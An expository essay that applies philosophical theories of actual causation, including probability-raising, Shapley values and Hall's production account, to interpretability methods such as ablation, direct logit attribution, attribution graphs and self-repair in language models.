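Ellery Eells (1991) called a cause negative if it lowers the probability in every context, and mixed if its effect varies between contexts. A head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others is a mixed cause. John Dupré (1984) thought Cartwright's requirement too strict, because discovering a rare gene that made smoking protective would not lead us to deny that smoking causes cancer. He proposed averaging the effect over contexts, weighted by how common they are, as a randomised trial does. In the table, the model would be right 65% of the time if the head were active on every prompt and 50% if it were never active, so the average effect is 15 points. Ablating the head would lower accuracy by only 9.5 points, because ablation can only remove activity the head already has.

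More recent theories replace conditioning with intervention. Pearl writes P(E | do(C)) for the probability that E would have if we set C from outside. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not change the chance of a storm, so the spurious correlation disappears. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, gives another reason for the change. If C is certain to occur, P(E | not C) is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero, but P(E | do(not C)) is still well defined. In a network, every activation is certain on a fixed prompt, so we cannot learn what would have happened without a unit by conditioning, but we can by ablating the unit.

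### A cause that makes its effect less likely

These theories describe what tends to cause what. They do not settle what caused a particular output, as a version of the backup network with chance in it shows:

- A = X
- B = X AND NOT A
- The token appears with probability 0.6 if only A is on, 0.9 if only B is on, and 0 if both are off.

On the clean input, A is on, B is off, and the token has a probability of 0.6. If we remove A, B comes on and the probability rises to 0.9. A therefore lowers the token's probability, and a researcher who ablated A would probably conclude that it suppresses the token. Yet whenever the token appears in an ordinary run, A is responsible, because B was off.

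Fenton-Glynn's own example involves two mafia bosses. Corleone orders Sonny, a poor shot, to kill a police chief. Barzini gives the same order to Turk, an excellent shot who will get his chance only if Sonny does not shoot. Sonny has a 0.9 chance of obeying and a 0.5 chance of hitting, and both of Turk's chances are 0.9. Sonny shoots the chief dead. The chief's chance of dying was

- with Corleone's order: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531
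- without it: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Corleone's order caused the death but made it less likely.

Fenton-Glynn's solution is to take Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition and replace dependence with probability-raising. C = c is an actual cause of φ if:

- PC1: C = c and φ both occurred.
- PC2(a): there are other units W, with some setting w′, and an alternative value c′ such that P(φ | do(C = c, W = w′)) > P(φ | do(C = c′, W = w′)).
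- PC2(b): the first of these probabilities remains higher than the second if we also set any of the units outside W to their actual values.
- PC3: C has no unnecessary parts.

In the chancy backup network, we can let W be B and hold it at 0. The token then has a probability of 0.6 with A and 0 without it, so A is a cause. In the mafia example, if we hold Turk's gun silent, the probability of the outcome is 0.45 with Corleone's order and almost 0 without it.

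PC2(b) deals with the opposite problem. Barzini's order raised the chief's chance of dying from 0.45 to 0.531, because Sonny might not have shot, but it did not cause the death. To make the death depend strongly on Barzini's order, we have to suppose that Sonny did not shoot. PC2(b) then lets us add the fact that Turk did not shoot either, and in that case Barzini's order makes the death no more likely, so it is not a cause.

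The result still depends on which variables the model includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies a simplified version of the definition to a rock-throwing example in which either throw may miss. Billy's throw wrongly counts as a cause unless the model includes variables for which rocks hit.

### Hitchcock's diagnosis

Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* gives a different explanation of causes that lower the probability of their effects. Suppose a golfer slices a ball badly, and it bounces off a tree into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one less likely than a clean hit would have, but more likely than not swinging at all. According to Hitchcock, neither comparison is uniquely correct. The slice caused the hole-in-one relative to not swinging, but relative to a clean hit, the ball went in despite the slice.

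Whether A appears to raise or lower the probability also depends on the replacement value used in ablation. Suppose A can take an intermediate value that still keeps B inactive but gives the token a probability of only 0.2. A's full activation raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 compared with that value, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 compared with zero, which lets B activate. A researcher who replaces activations with averages could therefore find that A promotes the token, while one who uses zeros would find that A suppresses it.

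Fenton-Glynn also favours including the alternative in the causal claim. But this does not help when A can only be on or off, because the only alternative to A being on is A being off, and the output is less likely when A is on. We can then count A as a cause only by holding B silent.

Hitchcock thinks the harder problem is events that raise an effect's probability without causing it. For example, two gunmen shoot independently at a vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits and the second misses. The second shot raises the probability that the vase will shatter from 0.5 to 0.75, but it does not cause the vase to shatter.

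Lewis and Paul Humphreys deny that this can happen when the outcome is truly a matter of chance. On their view, each cause contributes to a total probability, and chance alone then determines the outcome. Hitchcock compares this to two men who each put down a dollar, at the same moment, for two lottery tickets in both their names. If one ticket wins, there is no fact about whose dollar bought it. The vase is different, because one bullet hit it and the other did not. Hitchcock considers several replies in defense of probabilistic theories and finds none fully convincing.

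Drawing a token from a language model works like the men's lottery tickets. All the heads add their terms to the logits before the draw, and the draw depends only on the resulting probabilities. If two heads both raise the logit of "Mary" and the model then draws "Mary", there is no further fact about which head's contribution led to that result, so the randomness of the draw cannot make one of them the sole cause. Any difference between them must already exist in the forward pass, as it does in the chancy backup network, where B added nothing.

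### Effects averaged over prompts

Researchers most often report the effect of an ablation or a patch as an average over a dataset. This is close to Dupré's proposal and shows what usually matters, but it does not help with redundancy. Removing A from the two-copy network leaves Y unchanged whether X is 1 or 0, so A's average effect is zero for any mix of inputs. The same is true of B.

An average also leaves open what happened on any one prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often draw conclusions about single outputs, or about "the" mechanism of a behaviour, from evidence that concerns only averages. They use Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question, which they illustrate with a model's refusals of harmful requests:

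- Association: do certain activations predict refusal?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

If a patch raises the refusal rate over a set of prompts, we still can't conclude that it would have stopped a particular jailbreak. We also can't conclude that the patched units are necessary, because other pathways may be able to raise the rate too.

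Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common such gaps are, comparing what each method could establish with what the wording suggested. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. These are possible overstatements, because the result depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

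They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For claims about units, this is too pessimistic, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt without a unit and get an exact answer. The researcher must still decide which other units to hold fixed, a requirement that Joshi and colleagues also mention.

### Shapley values

We can also average over which other units are present while keeping the input fixed. In the two-copy network, removing A makes no difference while B is on but turns Y off if B is already gone. If we give these two cases equal weight, A has an average effect of one half, and so does B.

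Shapley values extend this to any number of units. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the output when only the units in S are present and the researcher has removed the rest. We start with no units, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of i is its average change over all possible orders:

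φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and n is the number of units. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the units in S arrive before i. The values add up to the difference between the output with all the units and the output with none. Two redundant copies therefore cannot both get zero, although both do under single ablation.

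The backup network gives the same values as the two-copy network if A and B are the units we add and remove, and D is free to respond:

| Units present | Two-copy: Y | Backup: Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

In the third row of the backup network, A is missing, so B activates. Whichever unit is added first raises Y from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so A and B each get a Shapley value of one half. Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish an active copy from a silent backup.

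The result for the backup network gets stranger if we treat D as a unit that can be present or absent too. The six possible orders then give:

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from D | Change from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, D | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, D, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

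A now gets no credit, while B, which was off in the original run, gets as much as D. This is because in the fifth row, A is added when B alone is producing the output. A switches B off, and Y stays off until D is added. This loss cancels the credit A gets in the third row.

These results assume that each present unit responds normally to the units around it. Researchers could instead set each present unit to its activation from the clean run, as in denoising. With A and B as the units, A would then get 1 and B would get 0, because B's clean activation is 0. The two copies would still get one half each, so this version distinguishes the two structures. However, A gets 0 once D is included, because D's clean activation turns Y on without A, and Y is off whenever D is absent, with or without A.

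Computing exact Shapley values for a whole model is infeasible, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 10⁴³ sets, so researchers estimate them by sampling. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) did this for the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, using an algorithm that takes more samples for the filters that need them. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. This shows that the filters together matter for the model's overall performance, but not which of them were responsible when the model recognised a particular photograph.

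### Measuring causes in bits

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, also average over the states of other units, but they ask about one particular transition from inputs to output. They adapted their method from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. For an input that is on and an output that occurred, they calculate

effect ratio = log₂ [P(output | do(input on)) / P(output)]

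and give every combination of the remaining inputs equal weight. An OR gate with two inputs is on in three of the four combinations, so P(output) is 0.75. Setting A to 1 guarantees the output, and log₂(1/0.75) is 0.415 bits. B has the same score.

Albantakis and colleagues then work backwards from the output to find its cause. A is on in two of the three combinations that turn an OR gate on, compared with half of all combinations, so it again scores 0.415 bits. They allow each output only one actual cause, the smallest set of inputs with the highest score. (For an outcome made up of several units, they also subtract whatever its parts explain separately.) When both inputs of an OR gate are on, A and B tie, so the cause is one of them, but which one is undetermined. For an AND gate, only one of the four combinations turns the output on, so the pair scores log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, and is the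 cause.

This differs from the earlier accounts. Halpern's 2015 definition treats the two copies as a joint cause, and the NESS test treats each as a cause. Albantakis and colleagues similarly find that A and B each have their own effect on the OR gate. But they treat an input's effects and an output's causes as separate questions, so an input can have an effect on an output without being its actual cause.

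The method gives no credit to inputs that lower the probability of the output that occurred. This helps at the last step of the backup network, where D is on, B is off and Y = D OR B. D raises the probability that Y = 1 and scores 0.415 bits. With B off, that probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so D alone counts as the cause. The method can therefore distinguish the backup network from the two-copy network, where the cause is undetermined.

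The account has more trouble with A, because Albantakis and colleagues consider only direct causes. They could in principle skip the intermediate step and relate A directly to Y, but they acknowledge that this ignores what the intermediate units actually did. It also gives a poor answer in the backup network, because leaving out D and B reduces the equations to Y = A OR X, and the cause is then undetermined between A and the input.

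The scores also rely on combinations that may never occur. In the two-copy network, A and B always have the same value in an ordinary run, but half of the combinations in the average have one on and the other off.

### Averaging over what to hold fixed

The framework by Urbaniak and colleagues, which scores necessity and sufficiency together, applies this kind of averaging to Halpern's definition. Halpern asks whether holding some set of variables at their actual values reveals that the output depends on the candidate. Urbaniak and colleagues ask how much of a weighted range of such sets reveals this dependence. They argue that this better reflects degrees of responsibility. For example, someone who drops a lit match beside a petrol pump is more responsible for the fire than someone who drops it far away and happens to set light to a squirrel that runs to the petrol station. Halpern's definition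 counts both people as causes, because in each case some set of fixed circumstances reveals the dependence.

The main example is a probabilistic version of the sexist bank, which checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men and rejects anyone it does not check. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. The table compares three scores for how responsible her gender and her credit were for the rejection. The first is Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

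| Score | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| New score, nothing held fixed | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| New score, result of the credit check held fixed in half the comparisons | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Alice's gender ranks above her credit only in the last row. In the first two rows, changing her gender to male usually leads to a credit check, which she fails, so her gender seems to matter less than it actually did.

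Her credit keeps a substantial score even in the last row. Urbaniak and colleagues intend this, and say that a preempted cause should keep a share that reflects the chance of the preemption failing, which here would be the chance that the bank did check Alice's credit. But most of the score, 0.156 of the 0.199, comes from the 70% of cases in which the bank would check her credit if she were a man but does not because she is a woman. Changing her credit alone has no effect in these cases, but the method also changes several variables at once. Changing her gender and credit together gets her the loan, so the method gives her credit a share of the result.

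The same thing can happen in a deterministic network. Suppose we choose a set of candidate units to change and a separate set of other units to hold at their actual values, with every such pair of sets equally likely. In these networks, a unit's score is the fraction of all pairs that change the unit and turn Y off. The third row uses the network with an added unit T for Billy's throw, so that B = T AND NOT D.

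| Network | Units we may change | Units we may hold fixed | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-copy | A, B | A, B | A: 1/5, B: 1/5 |
| Backup | A, B | A, B | A: 1/5, B: 0 |
| Variant with T | A, T | B | A: 1/2, T: 1/3 |

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, these scores distinguish the two-copy network from the backup network. B was off in the backup network, so changing it switches it on, which cannot turn Y off. In the third network, T was on, and it gets two-thirds as much credit as A even though D blocked its effect. All of T's credit comes from changing it together with A. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a score is positive if and only if it belongs to an actual cause. T has a positive score but is not an actual cause under Halpern's definition, so the equal weights used here do not meet those conditions in this network.

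One advantage of averages is that researchers can estimate them from samples. In tests with an hour of computing time, Urbaniak and colleagues found that an exact search for actual causes timed out at 17 variables. Their method handled somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the test, and identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so analyzing all of them would be near the limit of what the method could finish and well above the size at which it reached that accuracy.

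## The view that a cause is what actually wrote the output

Production accounts of causation hold that an actual process must connect a cause to its effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and only Suzy's hits it. We can establish that her rock broke the bottle by following the two rocks, without asking what would have happened if she had not thrown. In a neural network, the equivalent is to measure what each unit added to the output during one forward pass, without removing anything.

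### Conserved quantities

The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted to distinguish causal processes from things that only look like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* counts a billiard ball crossing a table as a causal process, but not a moving shadow or spot of light. Salmon's early test was whether the process can carry a mark. A scratch on a ball travels with it, but a red filter held against a wall colours a passing spot of light only there. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, argues that this test collapses into a counterfactual theory. The test concerns what would happen if someone marked the process.

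Phil Dowe suggested replacing marks with conserved quantities in *Wesley Salmon’s Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992). A conserved quantity is one whose total stays the same, such as energy or momentum. In his theory, a causal process is the history of an object that has such a quantity, and a causal interaction is a meeting of two processes in which they exchange some of it. Salmon gave up marks and accepted a similar theory in *Causality and explanation*.

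On this theory, absences cause nothing. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* gives the example of not throwing a rock through a window across the road. No process runs from this omission to the unbroken window, so the omission did not cause the window to stay intact.

### Hall's two concepts

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that we use the word "cause" for two different relations. One is dependence, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, where the cause helps to bring the effect about. Hall thinks that production has three properties that dependence lacks:

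- Transitivity: if c produces d and d produces e, then c produces e.
- Locality: an unbroken series of intermediate causes connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process produces an effect depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is nearby.

Intrinsicness is the most useful of these when causes are redundant. If Suzy's throw breaks the bottle when Billy is away, the same throw and flight also break it when Billy is standing by.

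Hall offers a tentative definition of production. A set of events at one time is minimally sufficient for an effect if the effect would still have occurred had nothing else happened at that time, and no smaller part of the set would have been enough. If there is exactly one such set at every moment leading up to the effect, and the sets at different times fit together, the members of these sets are normally the producers. If there are several such sets at some moment, Hall looks for a matching process in a simpler situation that has only one such set at each moment.

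In the backup network, either A or X would have been enough for Y, since X would have turned on B if A had been off. A produces Y because the process from A through D to Y matches the one in a network without a backup. Nothing in the actual run matches a process from X through B to Y, because B was off. In the two-copy network, both copies produce Y, because each copy's process matches one in a network without the other copy.

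### What a transformer could conserve

Some networks, such as LSTMs, carry a state vector from one time step to the next. For these, Mueller suggests analysing which components write to the vector and which erase from it, but leaves open what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer.

The closest equivalent in a transformer is the residual stream, because later units cannot overwrite a vector that an earlier unit added to it. A later unit can add the opposite vector, but both remain separate terms in the sum, so we can follow what each unit wrote all the way to the output.

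However, the residual stream is not a conserved quantity in Dowe's sense. When one billiard ball hits another, it loses the momentum that the other gains. An attention head that reads from the stream removes nothing from it, and can write a much larger vector than the one it read. The stream's total also changes from layer to layer. The stream records everything each unit wrote, but it does not show how much of a unit's output came from each of the units it read.

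### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses this record to divide a logit, or a difference between two logits, among the units that wrote to the final position. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace it to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. The credit of unit u for token t over token t′ is

credit(u) = write(u) · d, where d = (g / s) ⊙ (W[t] − W[t′])

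Here write(u) is the vector that u adds to the stream, and W[t] is the output direction of token t, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. Both g and s come from the final normalisation, where g is a list of learned weights and s is the standard deviation of the whole stream at that position. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The credits add up to the logit difference, apart from constant terms. The formula treats s as fixed, although removing a unit would change it.

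Suppose only two numbers in the stream affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". The difference between the two output directions is (1, −1), the learned weights are 1, and s is 2.

| Unit | Write | Credit for "Mary" over "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (4, 0) | (4 − 0) / 2 = 2.0 |
| Head 2 | (1, −1) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.0 |
| Head 3 | (0, 1) | (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5 |
| MLP | (3, 3) | (3 − 3) / 2 = 0 |
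| Whole stream | (8, 3) | (8 − 3) / 2 = 2.5 |

The MLP wrote a large vector but gets no credit, because it raised both logits equally.

We can do the same in the small networks, where Y turns on if its inputs sum to more than 0.5. Each input's credit is its activation times its weight, and every weight is 1.

| Network | Credits for Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two-copy | A: 1, B: 1 | 2 |
| Backup (B reads A) | D: 1, B: 0 | 1 |
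| Variant (B reads D) | D: 1, B: 0 | 1 |

All of D's input came from A, so D's credit passes back to A. B was off, so it gets none. From a single run, we can therefore identify both copies as causes in the two-copy network and only A's path in the other two networks. Hall's definition gives the same results, and we did not have to choose a replacement value or decide which units to freeze.

The credits from direct attribution are the same whether each unit was enough alone or both were needed. In the two-copy network, A and B each contribute 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so either is enough alone. If we raise the threshold to 1.5, Y becomes A AND B, but the credits are still 1 and 1.

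A head that adds 1 to the margin gets the same credit whether it raises the margin from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6, but the effect on the probabilities differs. If the only candidates are "Mary" and "John", the first increase raises the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 73%, while the second raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

### Passing credit back through the layers

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct contribution to the logits. In the Mary and John task, the heads that change what the name movers attend to can therefore get little credit, even if they are essential.

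Chen, Plaat and van Stein's method, UNPACK, continues backwards. It divides each unit's credit among the earlier units that built its input, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this until the credit reaches the input tokens. It splits each head's credit equally between its queries (what it searches for), its keys (what it matches them against) and its values (what it copies). The total credit stays almost constant because of how the researchers chose to divide it, including the equal split into thirds.

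When UNPACK traced the name movers' queries in GPT-2 small on 100 Mary and John prompts, the steering heads appeared every time, with a median rank of 1. When it traced the keys, the same heads appeared in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found by path patching, although UNPACK changes no activations.

These rankings left out layer 0, whose units got high credit on every prompt. When the researchers switched to prompts with no repeated name, the units that path patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but the layer-0 units appeared about as often as before. The layer-0 units resemble the oxygen in a forest fire, which Hall counts as a cause even though we would rarely mention it. The researchers needed the second set of prompts to separate such background causes from units specific to the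 task.

Hall expects production and dependence to coincide in most ordinary cases, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein found something similar in five Pythia language models. They scored how strongly each component fed later attention heads or MLPs, then cut that connection and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the rankings by these two measures had correlations between 0.72 and 0.96.

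### Attribution graphs

MLPs make it hard to trace credit backwards because their outputs are not simple sums of their inputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by building a substitute for the model that is easier to trace:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.
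2. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features and add an error term wherever the imitation is inaccurate. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, and the scale used in normalisation.
4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits, and remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

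The edge from source s to target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection with everything in step 3 frozen. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so the graph extends direct logit attribution to every feature.

A small 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph for this prompt has two main routes. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball.

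The substitute model might reach the same output as the original in a different way. Without the error terms, the best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by intervening on the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", they reversed the activations of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate routes compute the two digits.

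The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. Predictions were less accurate over longer distances. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the substitute model and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but they diverged more in later layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than single edges.

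These tests measure dependence, so they could fail to confirm a correct graph if the model has redundant routes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism can be important without being necessary, especially when several work in parallel. Their interventions hold attention patterns fixed and prevent MLPs in the altered range of layers from responding, which rules out some kinds of compensation.

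*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since extended the method to models that process images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) has extended it to image generators. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses graphs to trace how a model builds up a concept that a simple classifier can detect in its activations. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves the features by letting the number of active features vary between layers. With the same total number of active features, this method had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a cross-layer transcoder that gives each layer a fixed share. The replacement score measures how much of the influence from input to output runs through features instead of error terms.

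### Why a head attended where it did

Like the original method, the three extensions to new models and questions freeze attention, so a graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph accounts for this with an edge from the earlier "Sally" but omits the main step, which is how the model found the name that had followed "Aunt".

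Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. Before a head converts its scores into attention weights, each score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the position that is searching and one at the position it might attend to:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢ · W fⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the two features, fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions, and W contains the head's weights for matching queries to keys. In the Aunt Sally example, features for the names of aunts and uncles made a large contribution. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads, but needed fewer than half as many if they froze the attention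 patterns of the other heads.

This explains individual scores better than it explains attention. A head's attention is divided among all positions, so a head may attend to one position because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can find such inhibition by inspecting the results manually, but have no automatic way to identify the important cases. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to break down the matching of queries and keys, but still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

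### Double prevention

Inhibition is also the hardest case for production accounts in general. In Hall's main example, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Far from Suzy, Billy shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down, and she completes the bombing. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no process runs from the shot to the bombing. Hall calls this double prevention because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

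If we count Billy's shot as a producer, we have to give up the properties that made production useful. Suppose an alarm clock woke the enemy pilot in time to fly. Without the alarm, Billy would not have shot him down, so by transitivity the alarm helped to cause the bombing. But the alarm only created a threat that Billy then removed. Intrinsicness fails too, because the shot matters only if the enemy's commanders would have ordered an attack on Suzy.

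Ameisen and colleagues report a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress "can't answer" features that would otherwise lead the model to decline. A simplified version, with X for a familiar name in the prompt, is:

- K = X (the model recognises the name)
- F = X (the model retrieves the fact)
- R = NOT K (refusal, which is on by default)
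- Y = F AND NOT R (the model answers)

Y comes on if F − R exceeds 0.5. With X = 1, the results are:

| Unit | Activation | Credit for Y | Y if we set the unit to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

K writes nothing towards the answer, and the only unit it affects is off, so it gets no credit, even though the model would decline to answer without K. Standard attribution graphs also omit this kind of effect because they include only active features.

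### Counting inhibition or accepting two concepts

Dowe would accept this result and deny that K is a cause. But if the model invents a fact about someone it does not know, we need to explain why it didn't decline to answer, and an account that ignores K cannot do this.

Another option is to credit K for suppressing R. Because R is off, its edge to Y has the weight 0 × (−1) = 0, so we need to compare this run with one in which R was on. R's change from 1 to 0 then contributes (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, which we can pass back to K. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examined features that were active on either prompt. This method requires some idea of where to look, since there are tens of millions of inactive features. They suggest searching only features that a single ablation would turn on.

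The comparison also brings back the problem that production accounts were supposed to avoid. If we compare the backup network's actual run with one in which A is off, A gets a credit of 1 for turning on D and −1 for suppressing B, for a total of 0, as in ordinary ablation. If we instead compare it with the run on X = 0, B is off in both runs and A keeps its credit of 1. Once we count inhibition, the result therefore depends on the comparison run.

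Hall keeps both concepts. Dependence matters when we decide what to do, while production matters for questions such as whether something is the same electron from one moment to the next. In reply to the objection that one concept would be simpler, Hall says that it makes sense to look for a single concept first, but that this isn't evidence that one exists. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further and argues that philosophers should describe the many ways in which events are connected instead of seeking "the" causal relation. Andreas and Guenther disagree and offer a single definition that they say handles overdetermination, preemption and double prevention together.

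For K and F, keeping both concepts is useful because they serve different purposes. F produced the content of the answer, so someone who wants to correct a wrong fact should look there. Whether the model answered at all also depended on K, which direct attribution would miss, so K should be examined too if the goal is to make the model admit ignorance more often.

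## Whether removing a unit switches on a backup or releases a standing opposition

If removing a unit barely changes the output, a backup may have started producing the answer in its place. Or another unit may have been suppressing the answer in the original run and stopped once the removed unit's contribution was gone. This compensation, called self-repair, is preemption only in the first case, because preemption requires a backup that was inactive in the original run.

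Suppose a unit P adds 3 to the margin for the right answer. In one network, a counterweight N reads P's output and subtracts two-thirds of it, and other units add 2. In another network, P has a backup B, which adds 2 if P is off and nothing otherwise.

| Network | State | P | Second unit | Other units | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | Intact | 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Counterweight | P removed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
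| Backup | Intact | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup | P removed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing P lowers the margin by 1 in both networks. In the counterweight network, this is P's net contribution, because P raised the margin by 3 directly and lowered it by 2 through N. In the backup network, P contributed the full 3, but the margin falls by only 1 because B makes up the other 2 once P is removed. Ablation therefore understates P's contribution only in the backup network.

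Freezing the second unit does not distinguish the networks either. If we remove P and hold N at −2 or B at 0, the margin falls to 0 in both. We have to look at what the second unit writes in the intact network, or remove only part of P. If we halve P's output in the network with the counterweight, N shrinks to −1 and the margin falls to 2.5. In the network with the backup, B stays off because P is still on, so the margin falls to 1.5, which is lower than if we had removed P completely.

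### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named self-repair after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The paper studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top token with its total effect. They measured the direct effect by direct logit attribution, and the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers.

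They then removed one layer at a time and measured the direct effects of the others again. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top token. Many later MLP layers had been lowering that token's logit, and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues describe these two patterns with a toy model:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, and x equals u unless someone intervenes. Two choices of f make y independent of x:

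- Erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

These are the counterweight and the backup again, with complete compensation instead of two-thirds.

Compensation was strongest after ablations in the middle layers, when later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between the two patterns changed with depth, with attention layers contributing more after early ablations. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation tracked the loss most closely, almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less.

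The increases in attention layers are harder to classify. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and that sum can grow either because one head starts to write the answer or because another stops suppressing it.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because some of the model's parameters seemed to protect against damage that never occurs in use. They speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of the network by accident, which would reward robustness. This explanation isn't needed for a counterweight, because it also affects the intact model's output.

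### Copy suppression

Attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small opposes earlier units, which curbs naive copying and makes the model's probabilities better calibrated. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the head lowers a token's logit if earlier layers predict the token and it already appears in the text. This is the head's main role across the training data, and the researchers could explain 76.9% of its impact this way.

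Head 10.7 is also one of the negative name movers in the Mary and John task. When a head that copies a name too strongly is removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress. This drop in suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair on a narrow task, and other mechanisms produced the rest.

Releasing the suppression could bring the head's effect to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 favoured the right name after they removed the name movers. This may be because the earlier layers then favoured "John", so the head suppressed "John" instead.

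### Normalisation and anti-erasure

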